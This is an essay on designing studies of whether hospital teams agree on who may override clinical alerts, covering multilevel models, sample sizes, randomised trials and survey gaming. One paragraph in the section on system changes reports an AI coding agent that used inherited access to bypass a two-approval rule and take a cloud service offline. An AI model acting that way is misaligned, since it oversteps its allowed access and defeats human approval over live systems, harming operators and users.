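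A multilevel model does this. For each error that somebody noticed,

log-odds of stopping it = *β*₀ + *β*₁*W* + *β*₂*B* + *u* + *v*

where *B* is the team's average agreement and *W* is how far its agreement in this situation lies above or below that average. The term *u* allows some teams to be better than others overall, and *v* allows some situations to be harder. If *β*₁ is positive, teams do better in the situations where they agree.

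If 40 teams each notice the same six errors, the investigator has (40 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 195 independent comparisons after removing the averages for teams and situations. This is roughly what 194 separate teams would provide, so 40 teams might be enough to detect a correlation of 0.20 within teams.

This estimate assumes that disagreement has the same effect in every team, which is unlikely. A ward with an approachable doctor may suffer little from it. The model can let *β*₁ vary between teams, but the investigator then needs more teams. In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) found that ignoring such variation in simulated data raised the false positive rate from the intended 5 per cent to between about 20 and 50 per cent.

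The model also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next. In practice, an argument over the third alert may settle who decides about the fourth. Giving each team the situations in a different random order reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The analysis also treats the situations as a sample of those staff could meet, and ten is a small sample. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends about 40 participants and 40 test items for reaction-time experiments. Forty planted errors would be too many for one ward team, but the investigator could write 40 and give each team a different set of ten.

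Adding situations helps much less in testing whether teams with higher average agreement perform better than other teams. In simulations for a different kind of study, *Adequate Sample Sizes for a Three-Level Growth Model* reports 58 per cent power to detect the effect of a group characteristic with 30 groups of 30 people, and 87 per cent with 100 groups of ten.

### Clarifying authority in half the teams

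Even a strong correlation would not show that agreement prevents failures. A randomised study could test this. Before the simulation, half the teams would spend ten minutes going through the hospital's rule, stating who may override, delay or halt each kind of alert, and choosing who decides if that person can't be reached. The other teams would spend ten minutes discussing sepsis treatment, so that both groups had equal time to get used to working together.

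The conversation could be modeled on the trial in *Standards of resuscitation during inter-hospital transportation*, in which 17 physicians received a checklist before a simulated emergency and used it to brief an ambulance crew. For each task, they could choose among five divisions of the work, from "ambulance crew only" to "physician only". Ten minutes may well be enough, since in pilot work for *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, about five minutes together were enough to structure a resuscitation team, and longer periods brought no significant advantage.

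Analysing only the errors that teams notice could mislead the investigator. Suppose that, without clarification, teams notice 40 of 100 subtle errors and stop 30 of them. Clarification makes nurses check more closely, so teams notice another 20, but so late that they stop only ten of these. Teams then stop 40 errors instead of 30, but the share of noticed errors that they stop falls from 75 to 67 per cent. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that selecting cases by something the treatment may have changed can bias a result in any direction and by any amount.

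*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) describes three remedies. The simplest is to redefine the outcome so that it exists for every case. Here, that outcome would be the share of all planted errors that the team stops in time, which should be the main result. The second is to analyse only cases that would have produced a response under either treatment. The five revealed errors nearly meet this condition, provided the nurse understands the phone call in every team. The third is to calculate the best and worst effects the data allow, but these can be too far apart to be useful. When Coppock did this for an experiment on how friendly election officials' emails were, the effect could have been anywhere from −66 to 65 percentage points.

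The randomised study also needs more teams. If clarification raises agreement by one standard deviation, and this reduces failures by 0.30 standard deviations, each group needs 2 × 2.80² / 0.30², or about 175 teams, for a total of 350. Researchers could use fewer teams by having each one clarify a random half of its situations, but what members learned about one situation might affect how they handle the others.

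### Results that would count against the prediction

The investigator should state in advance what would count as failure. With 194 teams, an observed correlation of zero has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out a correlation of 0.20. With 85 teams, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21, so the same result would not rule out that correlation. The prediction would also fail if the relationship disappeared after the investigator accounted for cohesion and knowledge of sepsis.

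The randomised study would count most strongly against the prediction if clarification greatly increased agreement but teams stopped no more errors. If clarification did not increase agreement, the study would not have tested the prediction. If teams stopped more errors without agreeing more, the conversation probably helped in some other way, for instance by making people more alert.

A null result is quite possible. Zöllner and colleagues also randomly assigned their 191 teams to have no designated leader, a leader they chose, or a leader the tutor picked. Leadership had no effect on the share of time teams spent on chest compressions (*p* = 0.99) or on any secondary outcome. But doctors already share a standard procedure for resuscitation, so they may have had little to disagree about. Naming a leader also doesn't tell the others what they may do without asking.

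*Human factors in resuscitation*, a review, describes an observational study of 20 real resuscitation attempts in which teams with clearer leadership performed better. Leadership may matter more with real patients, or capable teams may find it easier to have a clear leader. Only the randomised studies can distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring again when the system or the team changes

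If the score predicts failures, organisations will need to measure it more than once. Delice, Rousseau and Feitosa (2019), in *Advancing Teams Research*, recommend assessing teams before, during and after events that affect them. A hospital can plan these assessments around a software update. If a sepsis system that used to recommend blood tests starts ordering them, nurses will need to know who may cancel an order, which they didn't need to know before.

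A change in an agent's autonomy can leave people right about who must approve its actions but unable to stop it. Wang and colleagues found that what people can stop depends on how an organisation has set up an agent as well as on the model. In a 2025 incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's high-level access, bypassed the requirement for two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. An engineer who told a survey that such changes needed two approvals would have been right about the rule, but Kiro was still able to bypass it. After any change in an agent's access, somebody also has to test whether the software enforces the approval rule.

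The effect of staff turnover is harder to judge. Bedwell's student teams worked in a simulated emergency waiting room, and some lost a member halfway through. The two remaining members rated their roles less similarly than pairs who had worked together from the start on the distance score, but not on the correlation score. Other teams had the departing member replaced by an experienced person from another team. These teams rated roles about as similarly as unchanged teams did, but their performance improved by only 0.13 points, compared with 1.87 for unchanged teams. That difference fell just short of significance on a two-sided test. Neither score for roles predicted how much a team improved.

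With 15 teams in each condition, these results are only suggestive. Still, they give a hospital reason to measure agreement again when somebody leaves and colleagues divide up the work, as well as when somebody joins. For example, an experienced nurse who joins from another ward may know how to treat sepsis but follow her old ward's rule about who may override an alert.

### When staff know the questions

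A survey about authority will make some people ask their colleagues or look up the rule. This helps the hospital, but the next score may then reflect the survey more than the training or update that managers wanted to assess. To check for this, the hospital can survey some wards later than others and compare wards answering for the first time with those answering again.

Staff may also learn the expected answers without understanding them. To check this, the investigator can include new cases that follow the same rules. If accuracy has risen from 60 to 90 per cent on the old cases but is still 60 per cent on new ones, they have probably memorised the answers. An occasional unannounced drill would show whether they can use what they know.

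The risk is greater if managers reward high scores. A head nurse who needs a good result could tell everyone to answer "only with the doctor's agreement" in every case. The nurses would then agree perfectly, and they might start to believe that answer.

Managers could also use the scores to assign blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people monitoring a delivery drone, uses an account of moral responsibility in which an overseer must understand why the harm happened and how to prevent it, and must have caused or contributed to it. A wrong answer on a questionnaire doesn't show that either condition was met. The nurse may never have received the rule, or her mistaken belief may have played no part in what happened to the patient. Agreement also depends on colleagues' answers, so a nurse who knows the rule will disagree with those who don't.

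A high score can also be misused. After an accident, a hospital might argue that a nurse's score showed she knew she could override the alert, and so she should have done it. But she may have known the rule and still had good reason to expect punishment for using it. Fear of being blamed this way would also distort later answers, so the hospital should promise before the first survey not to use individual answers in disciplinary cases.
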